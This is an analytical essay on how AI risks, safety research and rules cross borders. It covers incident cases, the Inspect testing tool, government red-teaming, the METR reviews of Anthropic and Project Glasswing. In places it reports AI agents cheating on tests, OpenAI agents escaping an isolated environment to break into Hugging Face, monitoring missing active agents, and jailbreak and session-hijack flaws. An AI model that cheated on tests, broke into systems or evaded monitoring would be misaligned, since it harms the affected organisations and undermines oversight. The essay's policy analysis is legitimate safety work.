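All four companies are American and signed the White House accord in September, so differences in national rules can't explain why one of these models cheated almost eighty times as often as another. Company policy can't fully explain it either, because Google's two models differ nearly as much as the best and worst models do. The weakest link in these results is a particular model, from the same company as one of the better ones.

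Gray Swan's figures don't contradict CAISI's, because cheating is a different fault from helping a criminal. Gray Swan's figures are more relevant to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which began as an attempt to cheat on a test. OpenAI has the best score, even though its agents caused three of the four incidents. The company may have learned from those incidents. Models may also behave better in test scenarios than in ordinary use, or OpenAI may have more incidents on record because it runs more agents and has looked harder for failures.

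A third comparison covers several companies in each of the two countries. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received grades in the C range. Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received grades in the D range. The grades depend on the institute's view of good practice and favor companies that publish a lot about themselves. Even so, nationality doesn't explain the differences among the American companies, two of which were graded in the same range as the Chinese ones.

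If differences between companies are this large, part of the weakest-link problem lies within a single jurisdiction. The United States could bring its least careful developers closer to its most careful ones without a treaty or waiting for China. This would not deal with foreign open-weight models. The test results matter less for those models, because a user who wants to misuse one can remove the safeguards the testers measured.

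### Whether developers move to escape rules

Warnings that strict rules will drive developers away are much easier to find than examples of developers leaving, and there is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its training to another country to escape a safety rule. Fattahi's forecast and the suggestion by Lancieri and colleagues that deregulation may have attracted companies to the United States both concern what firms are likely to do.

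Some of the warnings have come from the companies. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. According to TNW, OpenAI has since signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires companies to report cybersecurity breaches within five days, and has filed an incident report about the German wiki. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing in part that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could check the prediction. The milder SB 53 is now in force, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

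In 2024 Meta withheld an image-processing version of its Llama model from the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable, but released it elsewhere with open weights. Lancieri and colleagues call this kind of response withdrawal from a market. European companies lost a useful product, but withdrawal does little to prevent misuse, because anyone outside Europe could still download the model and use it against Europeans.

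The best evidence that training can move across borders comes from Chinese developers who rented computing power abroad to get around chip controls. Those controls kept them from getting chips they needed to compete at all. A rule that makes a developer spend a few per cent more on testing gives it much less reason to move. Large data centres planned in the Persian Gulf may make it easier to train models outside the United States, but cheap energy and local investment are enough to explain those projects.

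Developers would not escape the AI Act by moving their training elsewhere, because it covers any company with European customers. They can instead ask for exemptions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Australian copyright law so that they could train models. The Express Tribune reports that the government refused and told them to negotiate licences with the copyright owners.

A developer may also be able to avoid a rule without moving to another country. If legal duties begin when a model reaches the market, a company that keeps its most capable model for internal use may never be subject to them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI kept its prototype private for this reason, and there are good reasons not to release a model that is very good at hacking. But keeping a model internal has much the same effect on oversight as moving it to a lax country, and it costs far less.

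The lack of relocation is only weak evidence about the future, because American rules are still light and European enforcement is a few months old. A mandatory 90-day delay before a developer could use its best model would be a much stronger test. For now, little evidence supports the claim that strict rules merely push dangerous work into the laxest jurisdiction.

### From small incidents to large ones

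The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence of how likely one is. If catastrophes occurred at random at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years would be e^(−rt). About four years have passed since ChatGPT brought these models into wide use. Even at a rate of 0.75 a year, the chance of having seen none by now would be 5%, so four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates that hardly anyone has proposed. The models are also far more capable than they were four years ago, so the early years are poor evidence about the coming ones.

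We can learn more than this from small incidents, because they show which protections failed. At OpenAI, an isolated test environment did not stay isolated, monitoring missed agents that were active for weeks, and a foreign government had to wait for an email. A dangerous system could exploit all of these failures. The damage was small mainly because one agent was looking for figures on medical spending and others were looking for the answers to a test. If they had been trying to destroy data, they could have done far more harm with the same access, and neither country's rules would have prevented it.

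But people regained control each time. Hugging Face detected and removed the intruders, OpenAI shut down its prototype, and Services Australia confirmed the fault in its portal and worked on repairs. As long as victims can recover, the harm from separate incidents roughly adds up, as under the summation rule, and the developers who run the most agents will probably contribute the most to the total. The weakest-link rule would describe such accidents only if a single escape could do irreparable damage.

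Deliberate misuse is already closer to the weakest-link rule, because open-weight models trail the leading models by months and no strict jurisdiction can withdraw them. None of these cases involves an attacker who chose the least protected model and used it to cause serious harm that a better-protected model would have prevented. Until such a case occurs, the argument for the rule rests on how easily attackers could obtain these models. The observed damage came from frontier companies, several of which have comparatively good safety records.

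## Observed AI cases: how research, testing and rules cross borders

Safety research, test results and legal requirements also cross borders. They are easier to trace than failures because the people behind them usually want others to know about them. Public records clearly show who published a safety measure, but they are less complete on who used it abroad and contain almost nothing on how much harm that use prevented.

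### Tests and training methods

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. A tester supplies the tasks, decides which tools the model may use, and sets a rule for scoring the results. Inspect can run the same test on almost any model, which makes results easier to compare and saves each laboratory from writing its own software.

Testers in other countries have adopted Inspect. Epoch AI runs benchmarks with it, and METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, switched to it from its own software. The public collection of tests that accompanies Inspect includes several that Google DeepMind designed to check whether a model can hack or act stealthily. Inspect is close to a pure best-shot good, because Britain paid for it, anyone can use it, and a second program of equal quality would add little. But tests only measure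 a danger, and someone still has to act on the results.

Evidence of use in China is clearer for published test questions than for Inspect. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek described testing its R1 model on six public sets of safety questions, including HarmBench, which the American Center for AI Safety helped to create. DeepSeek judged R1 about as safe as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with a filter that checks conversations for dangerous content. The filter is part of DeepSeek's service, so anyone who downloads R1 has to build their own.

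DeepSeek had adopted American tests and published its results, but in CAISI's jailbreak test that same month, DeepSeek's models were still much easier to misuse than the American models.

Training methods have also crossed borders. Anthropic published constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to make models less harmful. The model criticizes its own answers against a list of written principles, and its judgements replace some human ratings. Two years later, DeepSeek credited the method by name in the technical report on its V3 model. DeepSeek had used it mainly to improve answers to open-ended questions, which a program can't check for correctness. The method reached China quickly, but this doesn't show whether it made DeepSeek's models safer.

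Some published methods would do the most good if adopted by the developers who are least likely to use them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from models' training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Researchers at the UK institute took part in this work, which addresses the main weakness of open-weight models. However, only the developer can filter the data, and must do so before training the model. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing facts in a prompt.

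### Government tests of company models

When a government institute finds a fault in a model before or soon after release, the developer can correct it for users everywhere. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed the product in response to some of them.

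Anthropic reported similar benefits that month. The government testers found one jailbreak serious enough that the company redesigned part of its safeguards. A user in Brazil or Kenya benefited from these repairs even though their own government did nothing.

The two institutes found different faults, so the second tester's work was useful even though the first was competent. That makes testing a better-shot good, like the two polio vaccines in Arce and Sandler's example. However, the accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to disclose, and neither company published an estimate of how many attacks the fixes prevented.

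Governments without testers of their own can also learn of risks from published results. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the AI Security Institute (2026) reported on 2 December that it had tested unreleased models and found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Governments that read the report still depend on the developers to change the models.

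Neither the British nor the American institute can block a release. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after people had begun downloading them. A warning at that stage can lead a company to choose another model, but it doesn't change the copies people already have.

Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, formed an international network of such institutes in November 2024. China did not join. The members mostly share methods. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. A later exercise compared how models behaved in ten languages. Both exercises used models whose weights were already public, so the institutes needed no confidentiality agreements. The network has made it easier for one country to trust another's measurements,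 but these exercises revealed little about the unreleased systems that caused the incidents of 2026.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A government that relies on someone else's assessment needs to know what it is based on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both released and unreleased models, which is more than most laws require. METR read the internal version, while the public received a redacted one.

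In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI systems having unintended goals) was low in July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

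Anthropic had the right to veto the METR review or cut any part of it, and cut nothing. But Jurkovic and colleagues had seen examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator who had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. After the review, the regulator knows to trust the monitoring less, but without the examples can't judge how much less or look for the same weakness at another company.

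METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic restricted what METR could publish more tightly this time, redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

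The British Parliament then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. According to her summary of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and more than half of that acceleration probably came from using AI in research. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and pointed out that reasons for not publishing the text did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

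Byrne has a point, since a committee could read the evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. Britain has one of the world's best AI testing institutes and good relations with Anthropic, so if its legislators have to take METR's conclusions on trust, legislators in most other countries are in a weaker position.

Even a small difference between the public and private versions of a report can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report on this question. The public version put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed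 that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Secrecy on this scale is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld almost nothing that was important to the study's conclusions. Outside review can also improve the reports companies publish. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and in May METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. Companies seem more willing to share evidence of how their safeguards fail than of how fast their research is going, which a competitor could use.

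### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to protect the world with a single AI system began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public so that these organizations could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148. People use Firefox all over the world, so the repairs reached users across borders as soon as they installed the new version.

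Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Here the numbers fall steeply at each step:

| Step, by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw that it rated serious | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
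| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked at maintainers' request. Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove real and serious, so maintainers had repaired about 2% of the likely total and 14% of those they knew about. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and 97 of them (about 6%) had been repaired, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the open-source security site Openwall (2026).

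Some of this has innocent explanations. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thinks it missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But several maintainers said they had too little time, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Having twice as many people to write and check repairs might have raised the number made that month, but finding twice as many flaws would hardly have done so.

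A comparison in the same update supports this. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, which they could change without waiting for a volunteer. That was many more repairs than the best model produced in open-source software, although the flaws the companies fixed may have been less serious on average.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, notes how few of the flaws had been repaired, and objects that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because they would help attackers, but this also meant that outsiders could not check most of the claims in May. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and took a position between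 Anthropic's and Schneier's, reporting a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

Anthropic widened access in June. *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* (2026) reports a figure of 150 organizations in 15 countries, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, though reports of the total differ. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards getting fixes written and installed, where the May figures suggest help was most needed.

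Anthropic can refuse anyone access to Mythos, and does not sell to companies based in China, but it can't control who installs repairs for the flaws Mythos finds in open-source software. A Chinese hospital can install the repaired version of wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library in which Mythos found a way to forge a website's credentials. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, and their owners are protected from this flaw once they have the new version.

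Owners who don't install a security patch may be worse off after its release, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw in unpatched devices. The best defender's work can therefore increase the danger to the slowest users, which a pure best-shot rule does not account for.

The restriction on Mythos also gave defenders less time than it might seem. On 9 June, about two months after the project began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By July, OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face. Two months would be enough for most individual repairs, since Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but a few overworked people could not handle thousands of repairs in that time.

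### From company policies to laws

The idea of tying safeguards to dangerous abilities spread from a few organizations to several governments. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy, partly inspired by METR, that required stronger safeguards once a model passed certain thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, published a framework with similar thresholds. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 then allowed governments to demand such policies.

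The leading developers had adopted safety policies before any law required them, so it is hard to credit the laws with much of what developers now do worldwide. The companies also helped to write the rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

A law may even encourage a company to separate its legal duties from its voluntary promises. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that Anthropic was the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei says the separate framework is necessary for flexibility. Both positions are understandable, since a company that makes every voluntary promise legally binding risks a penalty for promising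 more than its competitors. But with two documents, Californian law guarantees the rest of the world only what is in the weaker one.

The clearest worldwide effect of SB 53 is that regulators anywhere, including in India, can read the safety frameworks that developers publish. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and they send their summaries of the risks from internal use to California's emergency office rather than publishing them. Under the EU code, developers send the detailed report on each model to the AI Office and publish a summary only where one is needed to deal with the risk. Much of what strict jurisdictions learn about frontier AI therefore stays with their own officials.

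An older case shows how one country's demand can produce both local and global changes. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Before it returned, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. That same week, it gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI did not attribute this change to Italy, but the timing suggests some influence. Privacy settings are easy to offer to everyone or restrict to one country. Safeguards trained into a model are much harder to vary by country, so they should spread further if a law ever requires them. It is difficult to find a documented case in which SB 53 or the EU code led a developer to add such a safeguard.

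Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act also binds non-signers, who have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one most relevant to catastrophic risk. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published that August. The non-signers included some of the main publishers of open-weight models, whose safety matters most to people outside the developer's own market.

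### When safety work makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research, at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers around the world soon adopted the method, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

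Its commercial value probably explains why it spread so quickly. A safeguard that only adds cost has no such appeal. Amodei lists Anthropic's strict biological filters among measures that were commercially costly, and a developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay for similar filters. Other countries may therefore most readily adopt the published safety methods that also make AI more powerful, as DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI suggests.

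The benefits and dangers of Mythos are hard to separate, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The UK institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic conceded in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It could share the benefits safely only by distributing repairs and restricting access to the model.

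That solution isn't always available. METR's redacted evidence concerned how fast AI was improving AI, which a government would need to know to judge the danger and a rival developer would want to copy. Blomquist and colleagues describe this safety-capability paradox. The United States similarly refused to share complex weapon-safety devices with China, but here a private company decides what to withhold from its rivals, and the public can't see that information either.

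### How well the best-shot rule fits

The rule fits Inspect well and government testing fairly well, though a second tester adds some value. Blomquist and colleagues describe a related idea, the "privileged group" of states that have enough resources and enough to gain to provide a public good whatever others do. Britain's institute has acted much like a member of such a group, and so has Anthropic in scanning other people's software. In these cases nobody had to wait for a treaty or for the least willing country.

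The fit is much worse for protection itself. Glasswing's results depended on people checking flaws, writing repairs and installing them, and the slowest step set the pace. That step was slow because labour was short, which had little to do with how strict any jurisdiction was. This is hopeful for governments, because any country could pay maintainers, and doing so would cost far less than training a frontier model.

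Nobody can yet say how much catastrophic risk these contributions have removed. Counts of flaws and lists of users measure effort better than they measure safety, and an attack that fails because somebody repaired a flaw usually leaves no record. Anthropic's May update describes only one specific harm that was prevented, a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a partner bank. That harm was far from catastrophic, and the bank had access to the model.

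The best contributor may also do less if even one competitor is lax. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, governments and cloud companies would file in advance what they would do in a given emergency. Each could then plan around the others' responses, though the registry would help only if the least careful developers filed honest plans and kept to them.

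## Comparing jurisdictions: can a local trial of AI rules be independent?

Governments could find out which AI rules work by comparing places that have a rule with places that don't. Americans often describe their states as laboratories, an image that comes from a 1932 Supreme Court case. Oklahoma had begun in the 1920s to require a licence to make and sell ice, and it could refuse one where the existing supply was adequate. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law and won, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts. Justice Louis Brandeis, in *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*, thought the Court should have let Oklahoma continue, and wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

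The ice trade came close to meeting that condition. Ice is heavy and melts, and in Oklahoma City in April 1930 only about 3% of sales went to cool railway cars. If licensing had raised the price, Oklahomans would have paid it while people elsewhere observed the effect. But not every state waited for the results. By the time of the case, Arkansas had passed a similar law and legislators in five more states had introduced bills.

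Cai and Treisman (2007) note in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that lawyers have since used the remark to defend state control of matters as varied as assisted suicide and jury trials. Most effects of those policies stay within the state. Frontier AI doesn't meet the condition, because a model released in California can harm people in Kenya. A state that doesn't regulate its developers is also running an experiment, which may expose outsiders to more danger than trying a strict rule would.

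### What a comparison assumes

Let dᵢ be 1 if jurisdiction i has a certain rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let d₋ᵢ stand for the rules everywhere else. The outcome in i, such as its number of AI incidents in a year, depends on both, so we can write it as Yᵢ(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ). The effect of the rule on i is

Yᵢ(1, d₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, d₋ᵢ).

Nobody can observe both terms, because in any given year a place either has the rule or doesn't. Researchers therefore use a second place, which doesn't have the rule, to estimate what would have happened in the first without it. For this to work, the two places must be similar in other respects, and the rule in one must not affect the outcome in the other. Statisticians call the second requirement the no-interference assumption. It lets us drop d₋ᵢ and write the outcome as Yᵢ(dᵢ).

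If there are enough places, randomly choosing which ones get the rule meets the first requirement, but it doesn't help with the second. Vaccine trials have the same problem. Vaccinated people infect fewer of their unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing the two groups makes the vaccine look less useful than it is.

Brandeis's condition is weaker than the no-interference assumption because it rules out only harm to others. A rule that also protects neighbouring jurisdictions would meet his condition but still distort the comparison.

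### Three ways the comparison fails

Suppose two similar jurisdictions have ten incidents a year each, and one of them adopts a rule that cuts its own number to six. What a researcher would conclude depends on what happens next door:

| What the rule does | Incidents with the rule | Incidents in the comparison place | Apparent effect | Real change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents four incidents at home and none elsewhere | 6 | 10 | 4 fewer | 4 fewer |
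| Prevents four at home and three in the comparison place | 6 | 7 | 1 fewer | 7 fewer |
| Moves four incidents to the comparison place | 6 | 14 | 8 fewer | None |

In the second row, three-quarters of the protection also reaches the comparison place. This could happen if a reporting rule revealed a fault and the developer then fixed its model for users everywhere. The rule does more good than in the first row, but it looks much weaker. In general, if a rule prevents τ incidents at home and a share λ of that effect reaches the comparison place, the apparent effect is (1 − λ)τ, which is zero when the rule protects both places equally.

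A researcher who knew λ could correct for this by dividing the apparent effect by 1 − λ. But nobody has measured λ for any AI rule, and the result depends heavily on its value. An apparent effect of one incident implies a real effect of two if λ is 50%, four if it is 75% and ten if it is 90%. The fall from ten to seven next door doesn't prove leakage, since better models or luck could also explain it. Leakage also makes the effect harder to distinguish from random variation, because an effect a quarter of the size takes about sixteen times as much data to detect.

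Relocation, in the third row, has the opposite result. The rule prevents nothing but appears twice as effective as one that prevents four incidents. If weaker supervision in the new host jurisdiction turned the four incidents into six, the apparent effect would grow to ten, even though the total number of incidents rose by two. Frontier developers have not visibly moved abroad to escape safety rules, but a company could similarly shift work to internal systems that the rule doesn't cover, which would lower the official count without making anyone safer.

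Comparing jurisdictions fails in a more basic way when a catastrophe would reach everybody. Suppose a rule in one jurisdiction halves the worldwide risk, from 2% to 1% a year. A jurisdiction without the rule gets the same benefit, so the two have identical outcomes whether or not the catastrophe happens, and the apparent effect of the rule is always zero. Adding more jurisdictions wouldn't help, because they would all share the same outcome.

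The only other comparison is between the world before and after the rule. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower one, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the rule had reduced the risk. AI will also have changed a great deal in that time for reasons unrelated to the rule.

### Why states may run too few trials

Even when a policy affects only the jurisdiction that tries it, other governments can learn from the results. One good trial can inform all of them, so knowledge of the results is a public good, and close to a best-shot one. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that this discourages state politicians from experimenting. They may lose an election if a policy fails, while other states can copy a successful one without taking that risk.

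Suppose ten states are considering a new rule. A trial would cost the state that ran it 5 and has an even chance of showing that the rule works. If it does, each state would adopt the rule and gain 8. The expected benefit is therefore 4 to each state and 40 to all ten, so no state would run the trial alone, even though together they would gain eight times what it costs. Koleman Strumpf showed in a 2002 model that local governments can still innovate more than a central one in some conditions, which depend partly on how alike the local governments are. A state very unlike its neighbours can learn less from their trials, so it has more reason to run its own.

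*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) adds that states choose what to test. In slides for an earlier talk, Callander and Harstad point out that Brandeis's image assumes that free-riding won't undermine experiments and that the results will be useful to every state. In their model, states discourage free-riding by making their results less useful to each other. A state that expects others to free-ride can test something that suits itself but is of little use to them, so that they have to run their own trials.

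In a simple example, two states each prefer a different version of a rule, and a compromise lies between the two. A successful version is worth 10 to the state that prefers it and 6 to the other, while a successful compromise is worth 9 to each. Each trial costs 3 to run and succeeds half the time, independently of the other. If one state is already testing the compromise, a second trial of it helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds. This makes it worth 9/4 to the other state, less than it costs, so that state waits. If each state plans to test its own favourite, a second trial is worth 3.5 to the state that runs it, because even if the other's trial succeeds, it might replace a version worth 6 with one worth 10. This is more than the trial costs, so both states go ahead.

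Their combined payoff, after costs, is 7. It would be 7.5 if both tested the compromise, but then each would be tempted to wait for the other, and with only one trial the total is 6. So the states run trials that differ too much, and they learn too little from one another's results.

In the model, the remedy is for a central government to let the states experiment first and then harmonize their policies. If a state knows that the best result may become the national rule, it has a reason to experiment and to choose something that others could accept. In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander says this calls for a "clumsy central government" that can nudge the states in the same direction but can't dictate much.

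In the model, only information crosses borders. With AI rules, incidents and protection cross them too, so even a state with a strong incentive to run a trial may be unable to interpret the result. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, treat experiments as a continuum, from loose policy changes to trials that control carefully for other causes, and consider which level of government should design each one and which should carry it out. A federal agency could design a trial for several states to run together, sharing the cost.

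### What a local trial can measure

Local trials are most useful for measuring how well the machinery of a rule works:

| What to measure | Method | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Compare official reports with incidents that outsiders find independently | More reports may simply mean more incidents |
| Audit quality | Plant known faults in a test system and count how many the auditors find | Auditors may work harder if they suspect a test |
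| Compliance cost | Record staff hours and fees for each report or audit | A company that already complies elsewhere has little extra to do |
| Speed of response | Time each step from detection to report to repair | A company may be slow to record that it has detected anything |

The reporting rate is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody knows the true number of incidents. One way to estimate that number is a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a state receives reports of 20 incidents, and outside researchers independently find 15, 5 of which had been reported to the state. The state apparently hears about a third of incidents, so the true number is around 60. This assumes that researchers are equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. If company reports and researchers tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents, the true number is higher.

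A trial could also show whether a legal deadline shortens delays like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach, but not how much a shorter delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, because that depends on later steps.

Suppose a rule raises the chance that a government hears of a dangerous escape in time from 30% to 80%. If the government then has a 50% chance of understanding the report and, if it does, a 10% chance of being able to stop the system, its chance of preventing the catastrophe rises only from 1.5% to 4%. A local trial can give a good estimate of the chance of hearing in time, and emergency exercises might give some idea of the chance of understanding the report. But no trial of a reporting rule would measure the chance of stopping the system, which depends on how capable the system is. Similarly, doctors may know that a drug lowers blood pressure but not whether it prevents heart attacks,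 though they can eventually follow enough patients to find out.

Kevin Frazier of Texas Law argues in *The Case for Private AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that states often have no reliable way to review their rules after adopting them and gather far less data than a technology company can. He would rather have companies try different practices and copy the ones that work. This approach has some merit for questions such as how to handle customers' data, but it has a weakness for catastrophic risk, because a company may keep what it learns to itself. Company experiments can also put others at risk. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began as a test inside OpenAI.

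### A trial of an incident-reporting rule

The simplest trial would compare two states' reporting laws, but it would show very little because both laws apply to the same few companies. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company that has written a report for New York can easily send it to California the same day, so the two states' results might look identical even if New York's deadline had sped up reporting in both.

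A better trial would study organizations that use AI agents, because there are many of them and most operate in one place. Suppose several states test a 72-hour reporting duty on public hospitals, universities and government agencies in 30 regions. The states could impose the duty by instructing their own agencies and through public funding contracts. No organization would get the duty in ten regions chosen at random, and half the organizations, chosen by lottery, would get it in the other twenty. Organizations without the duty would keep following their existing rules.

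The outcome measure is the share of serious incidents that the state hears about within 72 hours of detection. To identify these incidents, outside reviewers examine a random sample of the agents' activity records in every group, without knowing who has the duty to report. They then check when, if ever, the state heard about each one. The states shouldn't count incidents from reports alone, because the duty itself changes how many people report. "Serious" should include cases where an agent enters a system without permission but does no damage, since harmful incidents alone might be too rare to compare.

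The results might look like this:

| Group | Serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
|---|---|
| Regions where nobody has the duty | 20% |
| Mixed regions, organizations without the duty | 45% |
| Mixed regions, organizations with the duty | 60% |

Judging by the regions without the duty, the trial raised reporting by 40 percentage points among organizations with the duty and by 25 points among their neighbours without it. The neighbours may have improved because staff trained together or prompt reporting became normal. A researcher who looked only at the mixed regions would see just the 15-point difference between the two groups and greatly underestimate the effect of the duty. With 300 sampled incidents in each group, the margin of error on the 40 points would be about seven points either way, and somewhat wider in practice because incidents in the same region tend to resemble each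 other.

The design detects leakage within a region, but leakage could also cross between regions. A software supplier might build a reporting tool for customers in the trial and then offer it to everyone. To limit this, the states should put organizations with the same owner in the same group and record which suppliers each one uses. If reporting in the regions without the duty jumps soon after the trial begins, and jumps most among customers of the suppliers most involved in the trial, leakage is the likely explanation, and the 40 points would be an underestimate.

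A frontier developer has more lawyers than a public hospital and more to lose from a report, so it might respond differently. But the trial would show whether people can write an accurate report in 72 hours and how many staff an authority needs to read the reports. Governments would benefit from knowing both before they rely on the same deadline for a system that has escaped control.

### State trials or one national rule

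American politicians are now deciding how far federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws, and so how freely states can run trials. In July 2025 the Senate rejected an attempt to restrict states from regulating AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of preemption think a tangle of state rules will hold back innovation, while opponents think AI is changing so fast that trying different policies is worth more than a uniform one.

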